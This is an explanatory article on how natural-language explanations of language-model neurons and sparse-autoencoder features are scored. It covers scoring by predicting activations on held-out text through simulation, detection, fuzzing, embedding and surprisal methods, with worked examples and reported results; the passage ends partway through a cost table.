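# Scoring explanations of model features by how well they predict activations on held-out test cases

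## Features, explanations and the idea of testing by prediction

In automated interpretability research, one language model describes in ordinary words, usually a phrase or a sentence, what the internal parts of another language model respond to. Because a description may be wrong, researchers test it by having a model read it and predict where the part will become active on fresh text. They then score the description by comparing the predictions with the part's measured activity. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) points out that the field relies on these scores as its main measure of whether the parts are interpretable at all, and also uses them to compare rival methods of finding the parts.

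### Neurons, features and how many there are

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model's layers compute long lists of numbers, and a neuron is one position in such a list. Most neurons do not track a single recognisable thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons.

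A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing that mixture. It is a small network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, the subject model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it by a pair of functions. Write x for the subject model's state at a token, a list of n numbers. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, and a decoder tries to recover x from that list:

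f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf(x) + c

The function σ sets an entry to zero unless it is large enough. Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c to bring x̂ close to x while keeping the number of non-zero entries in f(x) small, so the SAE has to reconstruct each state from only a few non-zero entries. According to *DECODE* (2026), typically less than 1% of the entries are non-zero for any one input.

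Each entry of f(x) is a feature. Scoring methods treat both neurons and SAE entries as quantities that take a value at every token, so "feature" can refer to either. The value at a token is the feature's activation there, and the feature "fires" on the token when its activation is above zero, or above a threshold the researcher states. For example, if a feature's activation is 6.1 at "stop" in the sentence "Please don't stop the music" and zero at every other token, it fires only on "stop".

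There are too many neurons and features to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for two of its Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. The successor release by McDougall and colleagues covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 16 thousand to 1 million features per SAE. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator rate features and neurons without knowing which were which, looking separately at weak and strong activations. They called the work "labor intensive", and it covered 162 features and neurons, about a hundred-thousandth of the number of features in the GPT-4 SAE.

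### From a corpus to a score

The usual solution is to have language models both describe the features and check the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes this pipeline and includes settings that give a fair idea of its scale.

They begin by running the subject model over 10 million tokens of web text, split into sequences of 256 tokens, and recording the activations of every feature. In an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of features per layer never fired in this sample, so they had no activations to describe.

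For each remaining feature, a language model called the explainer receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which the feature fires, with the firing tokens marked and the strength of each listed. In an example from EleutherAI, the research group that published an earlier version of this pipeline in July 2024, the marked phrases in three snippets are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most readers would explain this feature as "idioms", and a competent explainer should too.

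The explainer returns a short text, the explanation. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one GPT-2 feature has two explanations written by different models: "instances of the word 'stop' in various contexts" and "phrases related to stopping or cessation". Both are plausible, but they don't mean the same thing. A sentence about a factory ceasing production fits only the second.

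Next, a model called the scorer receives the explanation and held-out text, which the explainer did not see when it wrote the explanation. The scorer may predict the feature's activation on every token (simulation), whether the feature activates in a snippet (detection), or whether it activates on marked tokens in the snippet (fuzzing). Finally, the researchers compare the predictions with the recorded activations and compute a score.

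Writing an explanation and scoring it must be kept separate. Bricken and colleagues designed their test so that the scorer received information about a feature's activations only through the explanation. Otherwise, a good score might reflect leaked information rather than a good explanation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter separation. Its explanations come from one set of articles and its test items from another, each with about 500,000 tokens, and two models each write descriptions and test the other's.

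### Why prediction is the test

Checking an explanation only against the examples that produced it is a weak test, because people find patterns very easily. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the ten sentences that most activated each neuron they studied in BERT, an earlier language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia opened with dates and reported events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone who had seen only the Quora list would have written "song titles" with some confidence, but that explanation does not describe the neuron in general.

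Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the lists for randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But they also both saw one in 82% of the lists for random directions in BERT's internal space, which there was no reason to think meaningful. A description that reads well and fits its examples is therefore poor evidence. Testing it on held-out text is better, but that text has to differ from the original examples in relevant ways. More questions from Quora would probably have confirmed "song titles" as well.

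In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature description as a hypothesis about behaviour and grade the support for it. A label has weak support if it rests on selected activating examples. It has moderate support if it correctly predicts unseen positives (texts on which the feature fires) and negatives (texts on which the feature does not fire). Stronger support requires testing the label on hard negatives, which resemble the positives, and on deliberate counterexamples.

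Prediction also makes errors countable, because an explanation then works as a classifier, a rule that sorts texts into two groups. Paulo and colleagues argue for reading explanations this way. An SAE feature is zero nearly everywhere, so most of the variation in its activations lies in whether it fires, and only a little in how strongly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the claim in a strict form: an explanation asserts that the neuron fires on all and only the strings that the explanation describes. "All" can fail, and so can "only", and each failure has its own measure:

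- Precision is the share of the texts accepted under the explanation on which the feature does fire. It falls with every false positive, a text that fits the explanation but leaves the feature silent.
- Recall is the share of the texts on which the feature fires that the explanation covers. It falls with every false negative, a text that makes the feature fire but does not fit the explanation.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) put five medical experts in the scorer's role. They read machine-written descriptions of features from a medical search model and judged whether each feature would fire on a given passage, using 15 positive and 15 negative passages. Their pooled answers were right on 27 of the 30, with three false negatives and no false positives. All 12 passages they accepted were positive, so precision was 1.0, and they found 12 of the 15 positives, so recall was 0.8. The researchers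 had drawn these features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary features.

### The "stop" feature

The standard example of explanations that are too broad or too narrow comes from a real neuron. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later wrote that the neuron fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but that an explanation covering every "stop" still gets a high score. EleutherAI simplified this to a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which the explanation "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

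Suppose a test set has 500 snippets. In 40 of them "stop" follows "don't", and in 10 it follows "won't". The feature fires on all 50. Another 150 contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop" or "stop at the lights", and the remaining 300 do not contain the word.

| Explanation | Snippets accepted | Of these, feature fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" (too broad) | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
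| "stop after don't" (too narrow) | 40 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The broad explanation misses nothing, but it is wrong three times out of four when it applies. The narrow one is never wrong when it applies, but it misses every "won't stop". If the 150 snippets with "bus stop" and the like are removed, the broad explanation becomes perfect on both measures, although neither it nor the feature has changed. Much of the difficulty in scoring explanations comes from this dependence on which snippets are tested, since a random sample of ordinary text contains very few like the ones removed.

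Broad explanations are common, even when people write them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand and finds only 235 distinct labels. The label "plural nouns" is used for 101 of the features. The annotator added notes to some of these, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", which suggests that the features differ in ways the label leaves out. Such a label can be true of every example and still be too broad to explain each feature well.

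The size of the two errors in practice depends on who chooses the test text. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawing from roughly the top 0.6% by the original score. They built sentences around words that fit each explanation, and searched a corpus for other strings on which the neuron fired. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. On average, then, the neuron did not fire on about a third of the text its explanation covered, and the explanation missed half of the text on which the neuron did fire.

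### A short history

That original score came from OpenAI, which in May 2023 used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons by the simulation method. Most explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 reached 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. That October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same method to SAE features, using Claude as explainer and scorer, and found that Claude predicted features much better than neurons. In July 2024 EleutherAI introduced detection and fuzzing, which were far cheaper scoring tasks. The group estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model would cost about 1,300 dollars, compared with about 200,000 for earlier methods. Once scores were easy to produce in bulk, researchers began to examine the scores themselves. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) traces this work through sanity checks in 2025 to the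 finding by van der Ben and colleagues, in July 2026, that choices such as the corpus and the random draw of examples affect scores more than the design of the SAE does. In October 2026 Chen also reported that, on a large set of stored fuzzing items, a rule that doesn't use the explanation scored higher than the language models that were given it.

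## Simulation: predicting the activation at every token

Simulation demands more of the scorer than the other prediction tasks, because the scorer has to predict an activation for every token. Bills and colleagues credit the method to William Saunders, a member of their team at OpenAI. The scorer in this task is called the simulator, and the team used GPT-4 both as the simulator and to write the explanations.

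### From explanation to ratings

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team gathered its examples. The team ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training text and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, GPT-4 then received the five excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short explanation. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), OpenAI found that using more examples did not raise the scores much, and that including weaker activations lowered them.

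The simulator gets the explanation but none of the neuron's activations. Its prompt begins with an instruction to predict each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and a reminder that most values will be 0. The prompt then gives a few solved examples for other neurons, followed by the explanation and a new excerpt. The excerpt is listed one token per line, with the word "unknown" beside each token where the rating should go.

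OpenAI calculated the ratings from the model's next-token probabilities instead of having the model write them. At every position in a text, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next, even if the text already contains the next token. The model therefore gives a probability to each possible rating wherever the prompt contains "unknown". OpenAI's code keeps the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses them as weights to average the numbers, which gives the expected value. Suppose the model gives "10" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.3 and "0" a probability of 0.1, and spreads the last 0.1 over tokens that are not ratings. The expected value is (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.9, or about 8.2.

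In this all-at-once version, a single pass yields ratings for the whole excerpt, and the model generates no text. The token-by-token version prompts the model separately for each token's rating, showing it the text up to that token. Ten excerpts of 64 tokens each then require 640 requests per explanation instead of 10.

Both versions need the model's token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their simulator instead of GPT-4 because GPT-4's API did not return token probabilities. Chen ran the all-at-once prompt on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the software at first returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. In 21 of 100 trial sequences, at least one position had no rating among those 20, which made the whole sequence unusable, so Chen had to raise the limit to 100. When no probabilities are available, the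 model has to write its ratings as text.

### One correlation for all the tokens

The simulator's ratings and the neuron's activations are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would mean little. OpenAI compared them by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Write aᵢ for the true activation at token i and pᵢ for the predicted one, with ā and p̄ for their averages. The simulation score is

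r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The sums run over all tokens of all test excerpts, pooled into one list. A score of 1 means the predictions match the activations perfectly apart from scale, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Pooling gives a different result from averaging one correlation per excerpt. It also makes it possible to use excerpts in which the neuron is silent throughout. The activations in such an excerpt don't vary, so its correlation alone would be zero divided by zero, but in the pool, predicting activity there lowers the score.

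Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant to each, does not change the score. Multiplying by 3 triples every difference pᵢ − p̄, so the top and bottom of the fraction both triple. Adding a constant shifts pᵢ and p̄ equally, so their difference stays the same. OpenAI's procedure includes a calibration step that uses a fitted straight line to convert ratings into the neuron's units. Chen points out that this step does not affect the score as long as the line slopes upward. A nonlinear transformation can change the score. In Chen's example, predictions of 0, 1 and 2 for true activations of 0, 1 and 2 score 1, but squaring the predictions to 0, 1 and 4 lowers the score to 0.96.

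The "stop" feature from the previous section shows what happens to the score when an explanation is too broad. In the text "We won't stop at that stop", with each word counted as one token, the feature fires on the first "stop", which follows "won't", but not on the second.

| | We | won't | stop | at | that | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "the word stop" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
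| Prediction from "stop after don't" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the broad explanation, the average activation is 1.33 and the average prediction is 3.33. The numerator is 53.3. The denominator is 84.3, the square root of the product of the two sums of squares (53.3 and 133.3). The score is 53.3 / 84.3, or about 0.63. If the text ends before the second "stop", the activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 0), the predictions are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), and the same explanation scores exactly 1. The narrow explanation, read literally, predicts zero at every token, so it has no score on this text because its predictions don't vary.

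Suppose a feature fires with equal strength on k of N tokens, and the simulator marks all k of them plus some others, for a total of m. The score is √[k(N − m) / (m(N − k))]. When k and m are both much smaller than N, this is close to √(k/m), the square root of the precision. If the simulator marks only some of the firing tokens and no others, the score is close to the square root of the recall. A precision of 0.25, which "the word stop" had in the 500-snippet example, gives a score of roughly 0.5, and a recall of 0.8 gives roughly 0.9.

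EleutherAI criticised simulation as biased toward recall. If a feature fires on "stop" only in some contexts, a simulator could predict activation on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation. The criticism is fair, but the bias comes from test text that contains too few uses of "stop" where the feature is inactive. The correlation formula itself penalises false activations as much as missed ones.

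### Five top excerpts and five random ones

Huang and colleagues describe the usual test set as ten excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training text, five containing some of the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Each excerpt has 64 tokens, so the score is based on 640 tokens. OpenAI called this top-and-random scoring and also reported scores on random text alone.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on the OpenAI work, gives two reasons for mixing strongly activating excerpts with random ones. Most neurons activate rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain very little activity to predict. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and no short explanation can cover all of their behaviour. The strongest activations are more likely to share one theme, so a test that includes them can show whether the method would work on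 units that each respond to one thing.

The random excerpts test whether the simulator predicts low activations where the neuron is silent. Top excerpts alone would not catch a simulator that gave high ratings to everything on the right topic. But five random excerpts are a weak test. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the explanation covers is wrong. If 1% of excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The other 95% of the time, the explanation can get a perfect score.

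GPT-2 XL's scores were generally low on random text alone, while Atkinson and Feucht call the top-and-random scores "more encouraging". The difference is unsurprising, since the explainer received only top excerpts and half of the mixed test consists of similar text. A top-and-random score mainly measures whether the explanation fits the neuron when it is most active. Random text better represents the neuron's usual behavior, including the weak activations that the explainer was not given. A simulator can also raise its score on the mixed test just by telling the top excerpts from the random ones, without finding the right tokens inside them.

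### Results on GPT-2 XL

Most neurons scored poorly even on the more favourable test set. Chen sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's public release and found a mean top-and-random score of 0.160. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, so at a score of 0.16 the simulated activations account for less than 3% of the variation in the real ones. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's original prompt to generate new explanations for 10 random neurons in each of the 48 layers. With GPT-4 as the explainer and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator, the mean score was 0.121. They also reran a sample of neurons with published scores above 0.35, which averaged only 0.228 the second time, probably because the simulator was weaker and because selecting neurons by a noisy score favours those whose first scores were high by chance.

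OpenAI compared simulation with a token lookup table, which predicts activations without using an explanation. For each neuron, the table stores the average activation on each token and predicts that average in every context. In the six-token example, it would give both "stop"s the same value and so score 0.63, the same as the broad explanation. GPT-4 also wrote explanations from the highest entries in the table, which helps separate what the table misses from what is lost in putting it into words. The table is useful for finding neurons that depend on context, since it should predict those badly. Bills and colleagues report that comparisons with such token baselines revealed many non-trivial neurons, including some that respond to similes.

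Atkinson and Feucht describe scores declining from early layers to late ones, and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in early layers. Scores also dropped sharply when the subject model was larger. OpenAI suggested that the two findings may be connected, and that the later layers of larger models may be harder to explain. It isn't clear how much of the decline comes from the neurons themselves and how much from the explanation format. A neuron in a late layer may respond to something well-defined that takes more than a sentence to describe, or that people have no word for.

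Scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, and GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people. Asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise the explanation based on the neuron's responses to them also raised scores. Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that part of the gap between explainers came from the prompt format. With OpenAI's format of one token and one activation per line, explanations of random neurons averaged 0.096 for GPT-3.5 and 0.121 for GPT-4. A prompt that showed the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most active tokens raised the averages to 0.125 for GPT-3.5 and 0.124 for GPT-4, and used less than half as many tokens.

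The simulator also matters, because a good explanation scores badly if the simulator can't apply it. In 2023, larger simulators did better, but none matched people. Chen repeated the simulation in 2026 for the 400 sampled neurons, with GPT-4's explanations and OpenAI's test excerpts. The new simulators were Llama 3.1 8B and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text.

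| Simulator | Explanation | Mean score, 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | the neuron's own | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the neuron's own | 0.125 |
| Jev | the neuron's own | 0.197 |
| Jev | another neuron's | 0.017 |

Jev's lead over GPT-4 is statistically clear but small. It disappears in rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations, not their size. On that measure, Jev averages 0.074 and GPT-4 averages 0.083. Changing the simulator therefore did not make these explanations score well. The low scores of 2023 seem to be due more to the explanations, or to the neurons themselves, than to GPT-4's weakness as a simulator, although Chen did not test the strongest current language models.

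### Checking the score against the model and against people

A neuron's activations can be predictable without mattering much to the model. For this reason OpenAI treated a different measure, ablation scoring, as the more fundamental one. Researchers run the subject model, replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, and look at how far the model's predictions for the next token move. If the explanation captures what the neuron does, they should hardly move. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

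ablation score = 1 − E[D(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[D(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

m(x) is the model's normal next-token probabilities on a text x. m(x, n = s(x)) is the probabilities when the simulated activations s(x) replace those of neuron n, and m(x, n = μ) is the probabilities when the neuron is fixed at its average activation μ at every token. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over token positions. It measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. E is the average over texts.

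Suppose freezing the neuron at its average changes the output by 0.020, and replacing its activations with simulated ones changes it by 0.005. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.005/0.020, or 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, one no better than the constant average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Unlike correlation, ablation scoring depends on the scale of the predictions, because the model computes with whatever values researchers put in. A rating of 10, for example, has to be converted into the neuron's units before it is put into GPT-2 XL. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) therefore adds two scaling parameters to the simulated activations for ablation scoring but none for correlation, which this calibration would not change.

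Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute because every explanation requires new runs of the subject model. OpenAI found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for it and mostly used correlation instead. That agreement supports using correlation to compare many explanations, but it doesn't establish that any particular high-scoring neuron has the role its explanation suggests.

OpenAI also checked the scores against human judgment, because a model that both writes and reads the explanations could in principle use wording that predicts activations well but means little to a person. When asked, people preferred the explanations with higher scores. Lee and colleagues provide some independent support. Five of the researchers rated explanations from five prompt formats without knowing which format had produced each one. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the format with the best simulation score also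 got the best ratings (4.3 out of 5), and the format with the worst score got the worst (3.5). With GPT-4, the formats did not differ clearly in scores or ratings.

Later authors were still concerned about how the simulator affects the score. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* warns that using the same model as explainer and simulator may overestimate the quality of explanations. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) says it is difficult to know whether a high score reflects a good description or the simulator's skill at spotting patterns. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that any score from a language model is limited by how well that model understands the concept.

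Chen's results answer part of this. If Jev's score came from its general skill with text, it should have stayed about the same when each neuron received another neuron's explanation, but it fell from 0.197 to 0.017. Jev also gave GPT-4's explanations slightly higher scores than GPT-4 had, which would be surprising if they worked only through a code that no other model understands. However, Jev's developer does not disclose its training data, which may have included OpenAI's public release. The results also don't resolve the objection from *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. A simulator that doesn't understand a specialised term will give a low score to a correct explanation that uses it, and the reason can't be determined from the score alone.

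### From neurons to SAE features

OpenAI's team also applied the procedure to other directions in the model's internal space, as Atkinson and Feucht describe. The researchers started from a random direction and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. They then held the simulated activations fixed, adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with them, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours these directions because the procedure optimised the score used to judge them. Still, the result showed that a low average score for neurons does not prove that the layer contains nothing explainable.

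Sparse autoencoders offered a way to find such directions without using the score. Chen lists several early SAE projects that adopted OpenAI's loop of explaining and simulating, including Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. SAE features suit this method because they are sparse, and a simulator predicts zero most of the time. Sparsity alone does not seem to account for their better scores, however. Paulo and colleagues kept only the strongest neuron activations and set the rest to zero, and SAE features were still much more interpretable in a test that did not rely only on simulation.

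Jev and Llama 3.1 8B both scored higher on SAE features than on GPT-2 XL neurons, but their scores were still far from perfect. Chen tested 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small on 64-token windows of ordinary web text, using five windows in which each feature fired and five chosen at random. Jev's mean score was 0.331, compared with 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194, compared with 0.019 when they were shuffled. The subject model, the explanations and the text all differed from those in the neuron test, so the higher scores can't be credited to the SAE.

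Simulation is still used for both kinds of unit. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores explanations of neurons by the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out data, and van der Ben and colleagues include simulation among four scores for SAE features. The procedure has changed, however. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their simulator, Gemini Flash, as rating tokens, but their printed prompt has it estimate how strongly the feature would activate on each piece of text, and it writes its numbers directly instead of supplying probabilities. Two results called "simulation scores" may therefore come from quite different tasks. The compute required has limited the method more than these differences have. EleutherAI measured about 24,000 prompt tokens to simulate a feature on five examples, more than thirty times as many as for detection.

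## Detection and fuzzing: yes-or-no questions about a text

In detection and fuzzing, the scorer gives one yes-or-no answer per text instead of rating every token. This makes them cheap to run, which is one of the reasons EleutherAI preferred them.

### The argument for classification

Paulo and colleagues argue for treating explanations as classifiers. To support this, they describe a crude predictor that outputs a feature's average non-zero activation wherever the feature should fire, and zero everywhere else. They expect this predictor to capture most of the variation in the activations because SAE features fire so rarely.

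A short calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a feature fires on a share q of all tokens, and its activations on those tokens have mean μ and standard deviation s. The variance of the activation over all tokens is then

q(1 − q)μ² + qs²

The first term comes from whether the feature fires, and the second from how strongly it fires. A crude predictor that is always right about firing accounts for the whole first term. For a rare feature, with q close to zero, that is about μ² / (μ² + s²) of the total. The share is 80% if s is half of μ, but only 50% if s equals μ. This approximate share doesn't depend on q, so the argument requires the feature's non-zero activations to be fairly similar in size, in addition to the feature being rare.

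Paulo and colleagues also object that simulation focuses on texts where the feature fires. These are a tiny fraction of all text, so it matters a lot whether an explanation rules out the rest.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* makes two objections to yes-or-no tests. They don't check whether an explanation can tell strong activation from weak, and they may include no text on which a rare feature fires. The paper's example is a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and fires on about 0.01% of tokens. If its firings are scattered independently, the chance that it never fires in 100 random texts of 32 tokens is about 73%, and any explanation that rejects every text would then look perfect. This second problem comes from drawing all the test texts at random, and EleutherAI avoids it by deliberately choosing positives, texts on which the feature fires. The first objection still applies,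 because if the "stop" feature had an activation of 8 after "don't" and 1 after "won't", a yes-or-no test would treat the two cases as equal.

### Detection

In detection, the question is whether a whole text makes the feature fire. To compare ways of writing explanations, Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts per feature that made it fire, spread evenly over ten levels of activation strength, and 100 that did not.

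The scorer's prompt contains an instruction to decide which texts have a certain property, a few solved examples, the explanation, and five unmarked texts in shuffled order. The scorer returns a list of five digits, with 1 for each text on which it predicts the feature will fire and 0 for the rest. Researchers can also use the probabilities the scorer assigns to the two digits to measure its certainty.

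One of the solved examples has an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". A text about a tight end is labeled 1, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* is labeled 0. But a text about tackles and guards is also labeled 1, while one about a defensive end is labeled 0, although none of these positions is a tight end. In such cases, the scorer has to guess how literally to take the explanation.

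The "stop" feature shows how researchers turn the answers into a score. Suppose the 100 positives consist of 60 texts with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and the scorer applies the narrow explanation, "stop after don't", literally. With these invented numbers, the results are:

| | Scorer answers yes | Scorer answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires (100 texts) | 60 | 40 |
| Feature is silent (100 texts) | 0 | 100 |

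Precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.6. The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives accepted and the share of negatives rejected:

(60/100 + 100/100) / 2 = 0.80

Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average, regardless of how many texts of each kind the test has. This was useful in EleutherAI's first version of detection, from 2024, which had 50 positives and 20 negatives per feature. A scorer that always answered yes would have been right on 71% of those texts, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5.

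Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error an explanation makes. An explanation that produced a yes for all 100 positives and 40 of the negatives would also score 0.80, although it is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Telling the two apart requires the four counts, which delphi, EleutherAI's software library for this pipeline, reports alongside its summary scores.

### Fuzzing

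A scorer can do well at detection without being able to identify which token the feature fires on. Fuzzing tests this ability by marking some tokens in each text and asking the scorer whether they fit the explanation. The name comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program many irregular inputs to expose its weaknesses.

In a positive example, the marked tokens are ones where the feature fires, often only those above some threshold. The threshold was 30% of the highest activation in the text for the Neuronpedia runs that Chen analysed. The scorer again receives five texts and returns five digits, and it should accept a text only if every marked token fits the explanation. In the solved football example, the answer is yes for a text with "tight end" marked and no for a sentence about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked, even though that sentence is about football.

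There are two ways to make the negatives, and they test different things. In 2024, EleutherAI made them by taking texts on which the feature fired and marking random tokens on which it didn't. From each of ten activation levels, it used five correctly marked texts and two incorrectly marked ones. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score instead uses texts on which the feature never fires, with random tokens marked in the same proportion as in the positives.

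For the "stop" feature, a negative of the first kind might be "We won't stop at that hotel" with "hotel" marked. The scorer has to notice that the right word is present but another is marked. A negative of the second kind might be a sentence from a recipe with "butter" marked. Nothing in that sentence fits the explanation, so the scorer could reject it without looking at the mark.

EleutherAI reported in 2024 that fuzzing "utterly fails" to classify wrongly marked texts, and suggested that the task might be too hard for the scorer. The group found this concerning because the wrong tokens had been picked at random and should have been easy to reject. If a scorer accepts nearly everything, high accuracy on the positives carries little information.

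Later results are better, but they come from the easier kind of negative, all of them texts on which the feature didn't fire. Chen calculated a mean balanced accuracy of 0.838 for 1,001 stored Neuronpedia runs, so the scorers must have rejected about two-thirds of the negatives even if they accepted every positive. Chen also found that the pattern of marks can reveal the answer. The result therefore doesn't establish that scorers can now spot a misplaced mark in a text where the feature fires.

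### Right token, wrong context

Because detection hides the firing tokens and fuzzing marks them, a gap between the two scores can help diagnose a bad explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B that scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing. Its explanation began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The feature fires, for example, on "is needed" in a sentence that begins "This is needed because Magento".

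The scorer accepted the sentence when those two words were marked, since they fit the explanation, but rejected it when nothing was marked. It also wrongly accepted sentences on which the feature is inactive, such as one saying that paying to prevent larger problems "is better in the long run". Linking verbs occur in most English sentences, so the explanation does little to identify the sentences that activate this feature. This weakness hardly showed in fuzzing because the randomly marked tokens in the negatives are seldom linking verbs.

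The gap appears only if the token is common. The explanation "the word stop" also leaves out the context, but it would score close to 1 on both tasks, because random negatives rarely contain "stop". So a large gap suggests that an explanation has the wrong context, but we can't conclude from a small gap that the context is right.

Fuzzing can also give a high score to an explanation that doesn't predict which tokens activate the feature. Another feature in the same layer had an explanation about web addresses that contain query parameters, the part of an address that requests specific data. The explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to predict which parts of each address activated the feature. The fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish marked pieces of addresses from marked pieces of other text, which it could do without identifying the part of the address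 that mattered.

### Embedding and surprisal scoring

Paulo and colleagues also tried two methods that don't require a model to answer questions. Both give each text a number that should be higher for positives than for negatives. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

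Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small model converts the explanation and each text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar when the meanings are similar. Each text is then rated by how similar its embedding is to the explanation's. The researchers used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do much better.

Surprisal scoring measures whether the explanation makes a text easier to predict. A language model computes the probability of the text x twice, once after the explanation z and once after a fixed substitute z₀, which reads "Various unrelated sentences". The number for the text is

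log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A good explanation should raise the probability of positives more than that of negatives. For example, the explanation "idioms" should make "till the cows come home" more probable, but not a passage from a tax form.

Embedding scoring works poorly when the explanation is about grammar rather than subject matter. One explanation about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but a sentence containing "plus" has little in common with a description of conjunctions, so the similarity was low. Conversely, an explanation about words for movement and progression scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the positive examples mentioned movement, but the simulator predicted the wrong tokens.

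### Cost

The table gives estimates by Paulo and colleagues for scoring with 100 texts per feature. The token counts are for one feature, and the costs, in dollars, are for 100,000 features.

| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | 588 | 5,500 |
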